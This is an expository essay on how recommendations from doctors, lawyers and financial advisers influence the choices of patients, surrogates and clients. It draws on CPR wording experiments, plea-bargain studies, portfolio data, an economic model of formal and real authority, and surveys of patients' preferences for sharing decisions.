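Barnato and Arnold (2013), in *The Effect of Emotion and Physician Communication Behaviors on Surrogates' Life-Sustaining Treatment Decisions*, tested how much small changes in a doctor's wording affect surrogates' choices. They recruited 256 people for a simulated online family meeting, and each imagined that a parent or spouse was on life support with pneumonia and severe sepsis. An actor playing the doctor said that if the patient's heart stopped, the patient would have a 10% chance of leaving hospital alive with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which staff press on the chest and try to restart the heart. She then asked whether staff should attempt CPR.

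The researchers randomly varied several things the doctor said. The physician Widera gives the results:

| Wording | Chose CPR |
|---|---|
| Alternative called "do not resuscitate" | 61% |
| Alternative called "allow natural death" | 49% |
| Most other families choose CPR | 64% |
| Most other families choose no CPR | 48% |
| Decision described as the surrogate's | 56% |
| Decision described as the patient's | 56% |
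| No empathic statements | 59% |
| Empathic statements | 53% |

The largest effect came from the doctor saying what most families had chosen in her experience. This changed the share of surrogates choosing CPR by 16 percentage points, even though she recommended nothing. At least 16% of surrogates would therefore have chosen differently had she said that most families chose the other option. If each patient had a definite wish about CPR, one of the two remarks would have led these surrogates to choose against it.

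A daughter who doesn't know what her father would want might reasonably treat other families' choices as a clue. But the doctor said most families made one choice in the first version and the opposite choice in the second, so the clue could not have been accurate in both. The experiment was also hypothetical, and people who know a real patient's wishes well might pay less attention to the remark.

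"Allow natural death" and "do not resuscitate" both mean that nobody will attempt CPR, but "do not resuscitate" sounds like refusing help, while "allow natural death" describes something the family permits. About 128 people heard each phrase, so the 12-point difference is close to what chance could produce. An earlier study, *"Allow natural death" versus "do not resuscitate"* (2008), also found that people were more likely to endorse the order when it was called "allow natural death."

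Barnato expected the gentler phrase to reduce guilt as well, because relatives could feel that they were honouring the patient's wishes, according to Pitt Chronicle's *Doctor’s Word Choice May Influence Family’s Decision to Permit CPR*. Dawn Fairlie, a nursing researcher in New York, later ran an experiment that randomly gave people one phrase or the other in a written scenario about CPR for a loved one. The phrase made no difference to their decisional conflict, meaning their uncertainty about a choice that involves risk or regret (Medical Xpress, 2017). This result gives Barnato little support, but decisional conflict isn't the same as guilt, which may develop long after the decision.

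Doctors can influence a family's decision even by asking a neutral question. American hospitals attempt CPR unless someone has agreed to an order against it. Blinderman, Krakauer and Solomon (2012) argue that asking a family whether they want CPR can suggest that it might help, even when the doctor thinks it won't.

### When doctors should recommend

In a 2016 joint statement, the American critical care and thoracic societies recommended that intensive care doctors normally share decisions with the surrogate, who speaks for the patient's values.

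Under the statement, doctors should generally offer a recommendation after learning about those values, and should explain their reasons. They should distinguish advice based on medical facts from advice based on their own beliefs, and should not underestimate the influence of their recommendations.

The statement's sample dialogue is about a man who can no longer speak or understand speech after a stroke. In one version, his family has said that he would want to live as long as possible even if he could not communicate, and the doctor recommends brain surgery. In another, the family thinks he would not want such a life, and the doctor suggests removing the breathing tube and keeping him comfortable. The medical facts are the same in both, so the advice differs because of what the family believes the patient would want.

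The statement allows surrogates to take more control than this or less. Some will choose among the medically acceptable options themselves, while others can't bear to make a decision that will end in a relative's death. The doctor may then decide for them without requiring them to say yes, but he must know the patient's values, explain the decision and his reasons, and make sure the surrogate understands that she can object. Most of the announced plans that Batten and colleagues heard about did not clearly meet these conditions.

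The societies advise doctors to ask surrogates, when a difficult decision arises, how involved they want to be, because people often don't know in advance. This advice fits the divided response to the two videos, though the recordings from 2000 to 2002 suggest that doctors seldom discussed the family's role.

### Do recommendations relieve guilt?

Many doctors recommend less treatment because they want to take some of the burden of deciding off the family. About 19% of surrogates in intensive care have moderate to severe long-term regret about their decision, according to *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients*, a 2026 research protocol. A daughter given only a list of options may feel that she alone chose her father's death. If the doctor recommends withdrawing life support and she agrees, she can share the responsibility with the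 doctor.

The evidence that a recommendation has this effect is thin. *Current status and influencing factors of decision conflict among surrogate decision-makers*, a 2026 study of relatives of patients with severe brain injuries, found less decisional conflict among those who participated more in shared decisions. Involvement might reduce conflict, or relatives who feel surer of the patient's wishes might find it easier to take part.

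*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes a trial that gave surrogates emotional support and frequent meetings with staff. The surrogates rated the communication more highly, but their emotional burden was no lighter. In another trial, palliative care specialists met the families of patients with long-lasting critical illness. The meetings didn't reduce the families' anxiety or depression, and may have increased their symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Neither trial tested recommendations on their own, but the results suggest that better communication won't necessarily reduce families' distress much.

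Even if recommendations relieve guilt, they might do so by making the doctor's values decisive. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on severe brain injury, argues that doctors' advice to limit treatment strongly reflects their own beliefs about which lives are worth living, and cites research in which doctors tended to be too pessimistic about such patients. Luce and White (2007), in *The Pressure to Withhold or Withdraw Life-sustaining Therapy from Critically Ill Patients*, add that doctors and nurses sometimes press families to limit life support without good reason. A palliative care doctor interviewed by Batten et al. had seen colleagues prepare to withhold a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe for long-term breathing support, even though it fitted the patient's goals. These colleagues assumed that nobody would want to live that way.

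This objection assumes that the family would express the patient's wishes if the doctor made no recommendation. Often, families seem to follow their own preferences instead. *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, a report from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), summarises a survey in which people made decisions for imaginary patients who had left no record of their wishes.

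| What respondents wanted for themselves | Chose life-extending care for a patient with dementia | Chose it for a patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 11% | 49% |
| Life-extending care, despite disability | 51% | 92% |

The respondents' own preferences made a difference of 40 points or more, compared with 16 points for the doctor's remark about other families. The comparison is rough because respondents in the two studies answered different questions, but it suggests that if the doctor stays silent, the decision may be based on the values of the patient's daughter.

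Surrogates tend to favour the option most likely to keep the patient alive, as did the people in the vaccine survey who imagined choosing for a child or a patient. Research cited in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* found that surrogates do this even though they expect other people to take about the same risks as they would. A doctor who recommends stopping treatment could therefore bring the decision closer to what the patient wanted, if the doctor knows what that was.

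Doctors have to learn what the patient would want mostly from relatives, and the questions doctors ask can influence the answers. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, a 2025 review, suggests that asking what the patient would have wanted leads relatives to look for past statements, while asking who the patient is leads them to describe the patient's character. The review advises doctors to ask both questions, and also about the people who matter to the patient. Relatives may also misjudge how well they follow the conversation. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, a 2025 survey of Chinese doctors and surrogates, 88% of surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, but 76% of doctors rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse.

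Doctors can't replace relatives, because most patients want their loved ones to decide for them if they become unable to. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* presents this as the main objection to a model in which relatives only describe the patient's values and the doctor recommends the treatment. The objection is weaker when relatives can still refuse the recommendation. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, treats clear recommendations that fit the patient's values as a necessary part of shared decision making.

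That kind of recommendation is easiest to defend for the 72-year-old man because he had told his daughter what he would not accept. The doctor can apply the father's own standard, and the daughter can correct the doctor if he has misunderstood it. If the father had never discussed the subject, the doctor could only guess what he would want, and the daughter would have much less to check that guess against.

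## Do clients follow lawyers and financial advisers in the same way?

Lawyers and financial advisers, like doctors, recommend options to people who have the right to refuse them. Clients respond to this advice very differently. In one experiment, advice largely determined whether innocent students admitted to cheating. Most customers of a German bank, however, ignored its offer of free investment advice.

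### Which decisions belong to the client

Under Model Rule 1.2 (reproduced in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021), the client decides the objectives of the case, including whether to settle, and the lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue them. Most American states base their own rule on this one. A comment published by the Minnesota Legislature gives the client "ultimate authority" over the purposes of the lawyer's work.

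In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify, according to the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*. New Hampshire left this list out of its own rule because other important decisions by the client can also bind the lawyer, depending on the case.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) shows how firmly the law protects these decisions. McCoy faced the death penalty, and his lawyer, English, thought admitting guilt was McCoy's best chance of avoiding it. McCoy objected and testified that he was innocent and had an alibi. English conceded his guilt anyway, and the jury returned three death verdicts, as Justia's *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) recounts. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for McCoy, according to the Congressional Research Service's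 *Criminal Defendant's Sixth Amendment Right to Autonomy in Maintaining Innocence* (2018). It held that a defendant may forbid his lawyer to admit guilt, even if the lawyer has sound reasons for doing so.

McCoy won a new trial. Unlike a patient suing over an undisclosed risk, he did not have to show that the violation of his rights had affected the outcome.

This protection helps only clients who refuse their lawyer's advice. *Investigating Predictors of True and False Guilty Pleas* (Henderson and Levett, 2018) describes Danial Williams, whom Virginia prosecutors charged with rape and murder in 1997. DNA evidence excluded him, and he said he was innocent. His lawyers told him that pleading guilty might be his best chance of avoiding the death penalty. "I pretty much gave up," he said later. He pleaded guilty and did not receive a full pardon until 2017. McCoy had heard much the same advice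 for the same reason, and both men had the right to reject it.

### Injury and divorce clients

Douglas Rosenthal's book *Lawyer and Client: Who's in Charge?* (1974) contrasts the traditional model of running a case, in which the lawyer takes control, with a participatory model, in which the client shares in the decisions and makes sure the result is what he wants (Flood 2008, in *whos lawyer whos client*).

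Rosenthal interviewed a random sample of 60 people in Manhattan who had claimed compensation for injuries and recovered at least $2,000. He summarised each claim on a fact sheet, including the injury, the medical bills and the strength of the case against the defendant. Five experts then valued each claim without knowing what the client had received. Two represented injured people, two worked for insurers, and one had represented both sides.

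Rosenthal reports in *Evaluating the Competence of Lawyers* that the client recovered less than the experts' average valuation in 44 of 57 cases (77%). Clients who took an active part in their cases tended to do better than those who left everything to the lawyer.

If the experts' valuations had been too high as often as too low, only about half of the clients should have received less than the experts' figure. Many lawyers may therefore have settled for too little, but the experts may also have set their values too high, because they couldn't tell from a fact sheet that a client would make a poor witness. The active clients may have done better partly because people who ask more questions also choose better lawyers.

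An injury lawyer often has a reason to settle early. In a hypothetical case, a lawyer takes a third of whatever the client recovers. The insurer offers $9,000 after the lawyer has worked ten hours, and another fifty hours would raise that to $15,000. The client would gain another $4,000 by waiting, but the lawyer would earn only another $2,000, or $40 an hour, compared with $300 an hour for the work so far. A client who accepts the advice to settle may never learn what it cost him, and disclosing the conflict of interest might only make the advice harder to refuse.

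Divorce clients can also resist their lawyers without openly refusing advice, much like patients who fall silent after a recommendation. William Felstiner and Austin Sarat recorded meetings between American divorce lawyers and their clients, and argued in *Enactments of Power* (1992) that control passes back and forth between lawyer and client. Lawyers have a large say in what seems legally possible, but clients can hold back information, delay, or return to a question the lawyer considers closed. Recordings of this kind are good evidence of how clients resist, but they don't measure how often clients follow advice.

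### Guilty pleas

Most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, which accounted for 95% of felony convictions in state courts in 2004. In a plea bargain, the defendant gives up the right to a trial in return for a known and usually lighter punishment. Some innocent people accept these bargains. Nearly one in five documented wrongful convictions involved a guilty plea, according to *Reject the Offer* (Henderson, Sutherland and Wilford, 2023).

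Henderson and Levett tested how much advice affects this decision by accusing students of cheating, some falsely and some correctly. Each participant took a difficult quiz alongside another student who was secretly working for the researchers. In half of the sessions, this student asked for answers during a part that participants had to complete alone, and 91% of the participants who were asked gave them. The researchers analysed only the participants who cheated when asked and those who were never asked.

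The experimenter then accused both students of cheating. They could admit guilt, lose their credit for taking part and attend an ethics class on four weekends, or they could take the case to a student conduct committee. Most of the real students spoke to an "advocate", supposedly from the university. The researchers randomly assigned the advocate to recommend admitting guilt, to recommend a hearing, or to explain both options without favouring either. The rest decided without an advocate.

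The table shows how many of the 199 students admitted guilt. The figure for guilty students without an advocate is an estimate from the overall rate of 71%, assuming equal group sizes.

| What the advocate did | Innocent students who admitted guilt | Guilty students who admitted guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a hearing | 4% | 64% |
| No advocate | 35% | About 74% |
| Explained both options | 47% | 55% |
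| Recommended admitting guilt | 58% | 91% |

The gap in admission rates between students advised to admit guilt and students advised to seek a hearing was 54 points among the innocent and 27 among the guilty. Innocent students were, if anything, easier to sway, even though they should have had the best reason to resist advice to confess. Much of the gap among innocent students came from the advice to seek a hearing, which cut false admissions by 31 points compared with having no advocate. Advice to admit guilt raised them by 23 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

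The neutral advocate told the innocent students both that the committee might clear them and that it often punished people more harshly if it found them guilty. Even with this balanced information, almost half admitted to something they had not done. Adults who had read balanced figures about cancer screening were much better at resisting a doctor's advice, but they faced no penalty for making the wrong choice.

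The advocates also gave different reasons for their recommendations. One called the punishment a good offer, while another called it a bad one and said that the student had a good chance before the committee. Real lawyers give reasons too, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the reasons. The groups were also small, so the 4% probably represents a single student. An ethics class is also a much milder threat than prison.

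### When most people would plead guilty anyway

Henderson and Shteynberg (2019), in *Plea Decision-making*, asked people online to imagine that police had caught them driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.10, above the legal limit of 0.08. Their lawyer advised them either to accept or to reject a plea offer. Of those advised to accept, 91.0% did so, but 70.4% of those advised to reject the offer also accepted it.

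The recommendation gap is only about 21 points, so the 91% overstates how obedient the participants were. Given the failed breath test, most of them probably thought the offer was worth taking regardless of the lawyer's advice. The high rates at which patients follow their doctors have the same problem. The study's figures cover only the 302 people who correctly answered every comprehension question about the story, out of 554 who had passed a simpler attention test. The pattern was similar in the full sample.

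The researchers also varied how expert and how trustworthy the lawyer seemed. A trustworthy lawyer returned messages and was honest about the possible consequences, while an expert lawyer knew the case and the local law. When the lawyer advised accepting the offer, 94% of people accepted it if the lawyer seemed trustworthy and 84% if not. Expertise had no detectable effect on the decision, though it made people slightly more confident in it.

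This result is worrying because expertise is the usual reason for following a lawyer. Defendants can easily tell whether a lawyer answers emails, but they have little way to judge whether he understands sentencing. In this experiment, however, the lawyer without expertise admitted knowing little about such cases, and people still mostly accepted the plea. They may have relied on their own view of the evidence.

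Other experiments have found no detectable effect of lawyers' recommendations on pleas. Henderson and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results with an interactive computer simulation. In their second study, 282 people rated their willingness to plead guilty before and after hearing a lawyer's advice. Advice to reject a plea offer changed their ratings more than advice to accept it, mainly because it changed the minds of people who had been inclined to plead guilty. This fits the experiment with students, in which advice to fight the accusation also seemed to have the larger effect on the innocent.

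### What lawyers recommend

Wilford, DiFava and Henderson (2025), in *Demystifying the Plea Process*, surveyed 134 American defence lawyers and found that 54% hesitated to make an explicit recommendation about a plea and another 15% refused to. Like doctors who won't answer "What would you do?", these lawyers may want to leave the choice to the client. But an innocent client may be more likely to plead guilty after hearing only a balanced account than if the lawyer advises against it.

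When lawyers do give advice, it often depends on what evidence a jury would hear. Hellgren and Kassin found that lawyers were more likely to think their client guilty if the client had confessed, but more likely to recommend a plea only if the judge would allow the confession as evidence (Penn Today's *Disentangling the influences of defense attorney plea recommendations*). In another study, which Henderson and Levett cite, lawyers tended to recommend pleading guilty even when the client wanted a trial, particularly if the evidence was strong.

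An innocent client with strong evidence against him may therefore get the same advice as a guilty one. That advice can still be good, because pleading guilty may be his safest option if a jury would probably convict him and the sentence after trial would be far longer. But the choice between a certain punishment and a risky trial also depends on how he values his liberty and his good name, which his lawyer can learn only by asking.

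Defendants often have little time to talk with their lawyers. The lawyers surveyed by Wilford and colleagues reported meeting each client an average of 5.7 times, for about 45 minutes at a time. But in another sample that the paper cites, more than two-thirds of conversations lasted less than 15 minutes. About four in five American defendants have a public defender or a lawyer appointed by the court, so most can't easily hire someone else if they distrust the advice.

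### Financial advisers and their clients' portfolios

A financial adviser's clients can usually take their money elsewhere, yet they seem to hold much the same investments as the adviser's other clients. The main evidence comes from Canadian records for 1999 to 2012, which covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients (Alpha Architect, *Retail Financial Advice*, 2017). Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues found in *Retail Financial Advice* (2014) that advisers put clients into similar portfolios regardless of the clients' attitude to risk or stage of life.

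The version published in 2017 compared how well the adviser's identity and the client's own traits predicted the share of risky investments in a portfolio. The traits included risk tolerance, age, financial knowledge and how long the client planned to invest. The adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in that share. It also explained more of the variation in home bias, the tendency to favour investments from one's own country.

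An invented example shows what this means. Two advisers each have one bold and one cautious client:

| Adviser | Bold client's money in shares | Cautious client's money in shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 50% |

The bold clients hold 10 points more in shares than the cautious ones, but adviser A's clients hold 20 points more than adviser B's. So adviser A's cautious client takes more risk than adviser B's bold client. Because variation is measured in squared differences from the average, the adviser accounts for 80% of it and the clients' boldness for 20%.

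People might choose advisers who share their outlook, so the economists also compared the same client's investments at different times, which removes the effect of any lasting preference. They found that the adviser still mattered. In later work, they used a change in regulation that took effect at different times across Canada, and found that advisers cause more people to invest in the stock market.

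The adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted what clients held, even after the economists controlled for the clients' traits. Advisers also held the same costly investments as their clients, whereas the German psychiatrists often recommended a drug that their colleagues would not take. Many advisers therefore seem to believe in what they sell, so a client who asks "What would you do?" may get an honest answer that is no better than the original advice.

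These investments are expensive. In the 2014 version, Foerster and colleagues estimated that advisers raised their clients' expected returns by having them take more risk, but that fees of more than 2.7% a year used up the gain. In the published version, they estimated the cost at 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than that of a life-cycle fund, a ready-made portfolio that becomes safer as the investor ages. If $100,000 earned 6% a year before fees, it would grow to about $199,000 in twenty years with the adviser and $265,000 in the life-cycle fund. But without an adviser, some clients might have left their money in the bank.

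The Canadian records don't show how often clients accepted a recommendation, because they list clients' holdings but not what advisers told them to buy. Some clients may have overruled their advisers, but if many had, the adviser's identity would have predicted clients' holdings less accurately.

### Free advice that customers ignored

*Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya et al., 2012) provides the main evidence against the idea that clients generally follow financial advice. A German bank offered some customers free investment advice that was not designed to sell anything. Few accepted the offer, and even fewer followed the advice.

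One explanation is that these customers had not sought help. People who hire an adviser have already decided they want one, whereas the bank approached customers who may have been happy to choose their own investments. These customers resemble the laboratory students who gave other people's estimates too little weight. But this explanation can't account for why many customers who accepted the offer then ignored the advice.

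Ignoring the advice was also easy, because customers could keep their existing investments, whereas following it meant selling some and buying others. The students accused of cheating had not asked for an advocate either, since the experimenter made the telephone call. Yet their advocate's advice had a large effect, perhaps because they had to choose immediately between two unpleasant options.

### Comparing the fields

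| Setting | Who holds the formal right | Who asked for the advice | Can the client check it? | What refusal costs | How closely clients follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prostate cancer | Patient | Usually the patient | Partly, with a second opinion | Possibly the doctor's goodwill | 85% followed a clear recommendation; gap of 77 points before adjustment |
| Guilty pleas | Defendant | Often nobody, as the court appoints the lawyer | Hardly | A trial and perhaps a longer sentence, if the advice is to plead guilty | Gaps of 54, 27 and 21 points in experiments |
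| Injury claims | Client | Client | Only with another expert | Delay and the risk of losing | Not measured |
| Chosen financial adviser | Client | Client | Partly, as fees are easier to judge than future returns | Little | Adviser predicts risk-taking better than the client's traits do |
| Bank's free advice | Customer | Bank | Partly | Almost nothing | Few accepted the offer and fewer followed the advice |

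The client holds the formal right in every row, so that right can't explain why people follow some advisers and ignore others.

What clients lose by refusing doesn't explain it on its own either. They lose little in both financial settings, yet people who had chosen an adviser held portfolios much like the adviser's own, while the bank's customers mostly ignored its advice. The difference may be due to whether the client asked for the advice, but the table has only one case in which the adviser approached the client, and those customers may have differed from other investors in many ways.

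The figures in the last column cannot be used to rank doctors, lawyers and financial advisers by influence. The 85% figure comes from real patients, the guilty plea figures come from randomised experiments on people who were not facing prison, and the Canadian result measures how similar portfolios are. A fair comparison would need experiments in all three fields in which a professional advises against the client's first choice.

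## Does following the expert mean that the decision is no longer one's own?

Even perfect experiments would show only how far advice moves people. A client who gives up her first choice on her lawyer's advice may have lost control of her case, or she may have used that control sensibly by relying on someone who knows more. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask why people approve proposals they can't fully assess, which economists have modeled.

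### Approving without knowing

Aghion and Tirole (1997) wrote *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* with firms in mind, where shareholders formally control directors who often simply approve what managers propose. In their model, a principal has the formal right to choose among several projects, and an agent investigates them for her. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder.

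If the principal knows what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent knows, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because, choosing alone, she might pick a project that does serious harm. The agent then has real authority. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal knows the projects' worth and e is the probability that the agent does. If neither knows, they do nothing.

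Suppose the principal is a patient with E = 0.2 and the agent is a doctor with e = 0.9.

| Who knows what the options are worth | Probability | Who really decides |
|---|---|---|
| The patient, whether or not the doctor does too | 20% | The patient |
| Only the doctor | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | The doctor |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | Nobody, and nothing happens |

The patient can veto every proposal, yet the doctor decides in 72% of cases. If she gave him the right to decide and both worked as hard as before, he would decide in 90%. Her formal right therefore makes a difference only in the 18% of cases where both of them know the options (0.2 × 0.9).

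How much she loses by approving depends on how far their interests coincide. Let B be what she gains from her own favourite option, and let α be the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the doctor's favourite. Then:

Patient's payoff = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of informing herself

Suppose B is 100. Before subtracting the effort of informing herself, the patient gets 92 if the doctor's favourite option is as good for her as her own (α = 1), and 56 if it is half as good. If she refused everything she hadn't checked, she would get only 20. In this model it is rational for her to approve whenever α is above zero, even if she would usually have chosen differently had she known more.

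The model also explains why a trusting patient may not study her options. If she learns what they are worth, she gains B instead of the αeB she could expect from the doctor. With e at 0.9, the difference is 10 points if α is 1 and 55 points if α is 0.5. She therefore has little reason to read up on her disease if her doctor is diligent and shares her aims.

This assumes that the agent's proposal is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing. That isn't always true in medicine, where surgery can leave a man with a low-risk tumour worse off. Aghion and Tirole consider a variant in which one project would harm the principal. She can then refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. A patient who can't rank three treatments could similarly ask her doctor to show that his recommendation is better than waiting.

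### Why closer checking can backfire

The agent in this model investigates because he hopes to get his favourite project approved. He increases his effort, e, until (1 − E)b equals the cost of a little more effort, where E is the probability that the principal knows which project she prefers and b is his benefit from his favourite project. When E rises, his work is worth less to him, so e falls.

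Suppose the patient checks more closely, raising E from 0.2 to 0.6. This halves the probability that the doctor's proposal will count, from 0.8 to 0.4. Suppose it also halves e. The table shows the patient's payoff before the cost of checking, again with B at 100.

| How far interests coincide (α) | Little checking (E = 0.2, e = 0.9) | More checking, doctor works as hard (E = 0.6, e = 0.9) | More checking, doctor works less (E = 0.6, e = 0.45) |
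|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 96 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 78 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 64 | 62 |

Checking helps at every level of α if the doctor keeps working as hard, but only when α is below about 0.74 if he works less. In that case, a patient whose interests match the doctor's completely loses 14 points by checking, because the share of cases in which neither of them knows what to do rises from 8% to 22%.

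This effect is probably weaker in a clinic than in a firm. A urologist learned most of what he knows before he met the patient, and he has a professional duty to know it even if she overrules him. But he might put less thought into what would suit a patient who seems to have made up her mind.

Closer monitoring makes people behave better when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of cheating on taxes and embezzling company money. By the same logic, a patient who checks whether her doctor has mentioned all the reasonable alternatives should get a better explanation, because both of them know that leaving one out is a fault.

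The model also shows when an agent would prefer to keep the principal uninformed. Let β be the fraction of his benefit that he still gets, on average, if she chooses her own favourite. He gains from helping her to learn only if β is greater than e. A well-informed agent with e at 0.9 will help only if her favourite gives him, on average, more than 90% of the benefit he would get from his own. The obstetrician in *Montgomery* fits this pattern, since she kept quiet about a risk because she expected patients to ask for caesareans if they were told.

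### Why a high approval rate proves little

In the model, a patient who approves everything she can't assess will have a very high approval rate. So will a patient who examines every proposal, if most are good. Suppose three people must approve or reject 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are bad.

| Approver | Approval rate | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 50 | 0 |
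| Rejects 40 of the bad ones | 96% | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects 40 at random | 96% | About 48 | About 38 |

An approver who rejects 40 bad proposals stops 80% of the harm, but their approval rate is only four points lower than that of someone who approves proposals without reading them. Rejecting the same number at random would produce the same approval rate and stop almost none of the harm.

The careful approver has independent judgement, meaning that she would have rejected the proposal if it had served her own aims poorly. Her approval rate can't show this because it combines her answers to good and bad proposals, and the good ones are usually far more common. The relevant measure is the share of bad proposals she rejects. Someone who has approved every proposal may still have independent judgement if none of them was bad.

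Researchers would need to know which recommendations were bad for the men who received them to learn how many of the men in the veterans' hospitals exercised independent judgement. Whether a recommendation was bad for a man depends on how he weighed his sexual function against living with an untreated cancer, which his chart doesn't record. The web experiment in which a fictional doctor recommended against the obviously best treatment came closer to measuring independent judgement, because the researchers knew which advice was bad.

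### Choosing to let the doctor decide

Independent judgement may still be too much to ask. Carl Schneider, a professor of law and medicine at the University of Michigan, thinks many patients defer because they want to. In *The Practice of Autonomy* (1998), he argues that bioethicists increasingly treat making medical decisions as a duty, although many patients would rather not make them. In *After Autonomy* (2006), he criticised the gradual acceptance of "mandatory autonomy". According to the summary published by the bookseller Powell's, he accepts that many patients now want to decide for themselves and that virtually all want doctors to treat them with dignity, but he thinks most don't want the full burden of deciding.

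His reason is that autonomy, the right to run one's own life, includes choosing who will make a particular decision. The surgeon Gawande (2002), in *Whose body is it anyway?*, similarly holds that autonomy includes being able to give it up. If a frightened patient asks her doctor to choose between three treatments and he insists that she do it, he overrides the one decision she has clearly made.

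*Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* proposes making such delegation explicit. A competent patient could appoint her doctor as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another person's interests, and let him make certain decisions for her. This would be optional, so the fact that some patients want to keep control is not a reason against offering it.

The historian Rothman, in *Revisionism Misplaced*, replied to Schneider's book that this was not the time to bury autonomy. One reason for caution is that delegation and silence look the same to the doctor. A patient who says "you decide" has delegated the decision, but one who nods for fear of annoying the doctor, or who never realised there was anything to decide, has not. Schneider's argument applies to the first patient, but a doctor who relies on it without asking may be dealing with one of the others.

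### What patients say they want

Surveys support much of what Schneider says about patients. In 2002, researchers questioned 2,765 people who were representative of English-speaking American adults. Of these, 52% preferred to leave the final decision to their doctor, but 96% wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask for their opinion. So at least 48% wanted the doctor to decide, but only after consulting them.

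People seem more willing to hand over the decision when they are ill. Gawande cites a study in which 64% of the general public thought they would want to select their own treatment if they developed cancer, while only 12% of patients with newly diagnosed cancer wanted to. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites another in which 69% of just over 2,000 chronically ill Americans agreed that they preferred to leave medical decisions to their doctor. Older, less educated and sicker patients were more likely to agree. Sick people may understand better than healthy ones what such a decision involves, or fear and exhaustion may make them give up a say they would otherwise want.

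Answers also depend on the options that researchers offer. Many studies count patients as "passive" if they want the doctor to decide, whether or not they want the doctor to consider their opinion first. *Getting the right fit* separated these two groups when it asked 355 cancer outpatients about their last important treatment decision.

| Who decides | Patients who wanted this | Patients who said it happened |
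|---|---|---|
| The patient | 1% | 7% |
| The patient, after seriously considering the doctor's opinion | 34% | 26% |
| Both together | 32% | 27% |
| The doctor, after seriously considering the patient's opinion | 18% | 12% |
| The doctor | 15% | 28% |

Both extremes were more common than patients wanted. Almost twice as many patients said the doctor had decided alone as had wanted that, and some patients had to decide alone when they didn't want to. The three middle rows, in which each side considers the other's view, add up to 84% of preferences but only 65% of experiences.

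Hanamoto, Iino and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference*, found a wider gap in Japan. They surveyed 220 people with multiple myeloma who had not had a stem cell transplant. When treatment began, 44.5% would have preferred to decide jointly with the doctor, but only 21.8% did. The largest group, 33.2%, left every decision to the doctor. Only 23.6% of patients recalled a doctor asking about their preferences, whereas 67.5% of the 120 doctors surveyed said they had asked.

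The Japanese figures may overstate how many patients wanted a share in the decision at the time. Hanamoto and colleagues, one of whom works for the drug company Takeda, recruited the patients through a patient group, whose members are probably more interested in their treatment than most. Nearly 79% had learned of their disease at least three years earlier, so they were recalling what they had wanted at a time when two-thirds of them felt confused and only 15% knew much about the treatments. The doctors were not necessarily these patients' own, so the difference between 23.6% and 67.5% is hard to interpret.

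Hindsight can also bias answers in the other direction. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* reviewed 44 studies and found that about 60% of patients had the role they wanted. Most of the others wanted more say. Patients asked after the decision were more likely than those asked before it to prefer a passive role and to report having the role they wanted. Some of them may have adjusted their preference to fit what had happened.

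Patients in other countries report more deference, and sometimes more satisfaction with it. In *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, 40.5% of patients wanted a passive role and 50% had one, and most patients had the role they wanted. But patients who follow a doctor's advice don't always want the doctor to decide. In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, a study of 406 people with chronic diseases in Ethiopia, 87.2% said they follow their provider's advice even when they disagree with it. Some may think the provider knows better, while others may see no way to refuse.

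American cancer patients seem to mind being left out of decisions about their care. *Most Cancer Patients Prefer Shared Decision Making* describes a study of 5,315 patients with colorectal or lung cancer, in which those who said the doctor had controlled a decision rated their care lower. But dissatisfied patients may be quicker to say that the doctor controlled the decision, so the ratings don't prove that being left out caused the dissatisfaction.

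### Advice as help with deciding

Most patients, then, want a part in the decision but don't want to make it alone. In *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy* (1996), the doctors Timothy Quill and Howard Brody defended an approach that suits such patients. They objected to doctors who list the options but withhold their opinion for fear of swaying the patient, which leaves the patient free from influence but without the help of the doctor's experience. Under what they called "enhanced autonomy", doctors would say what they recommend and why, listen to the patient's view, and discuss any disagreement openly.

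On one view, a recommendation gives the patient something definite to test. A man who hears "I would have surgery, because you told me that waiting would torment you" can answer that it wouldn't torment him that much. If he hears only three sets of side effects, he has less to dispute. Philosophers who take a relational view of autonomy argue more broadly that people form their values and choices with the help of others. Someone who takes a job after a long talk with her sister has still decided to take it. On this relational view, influence is unavoidable, and what matters is whether it helps a person act on her own values.

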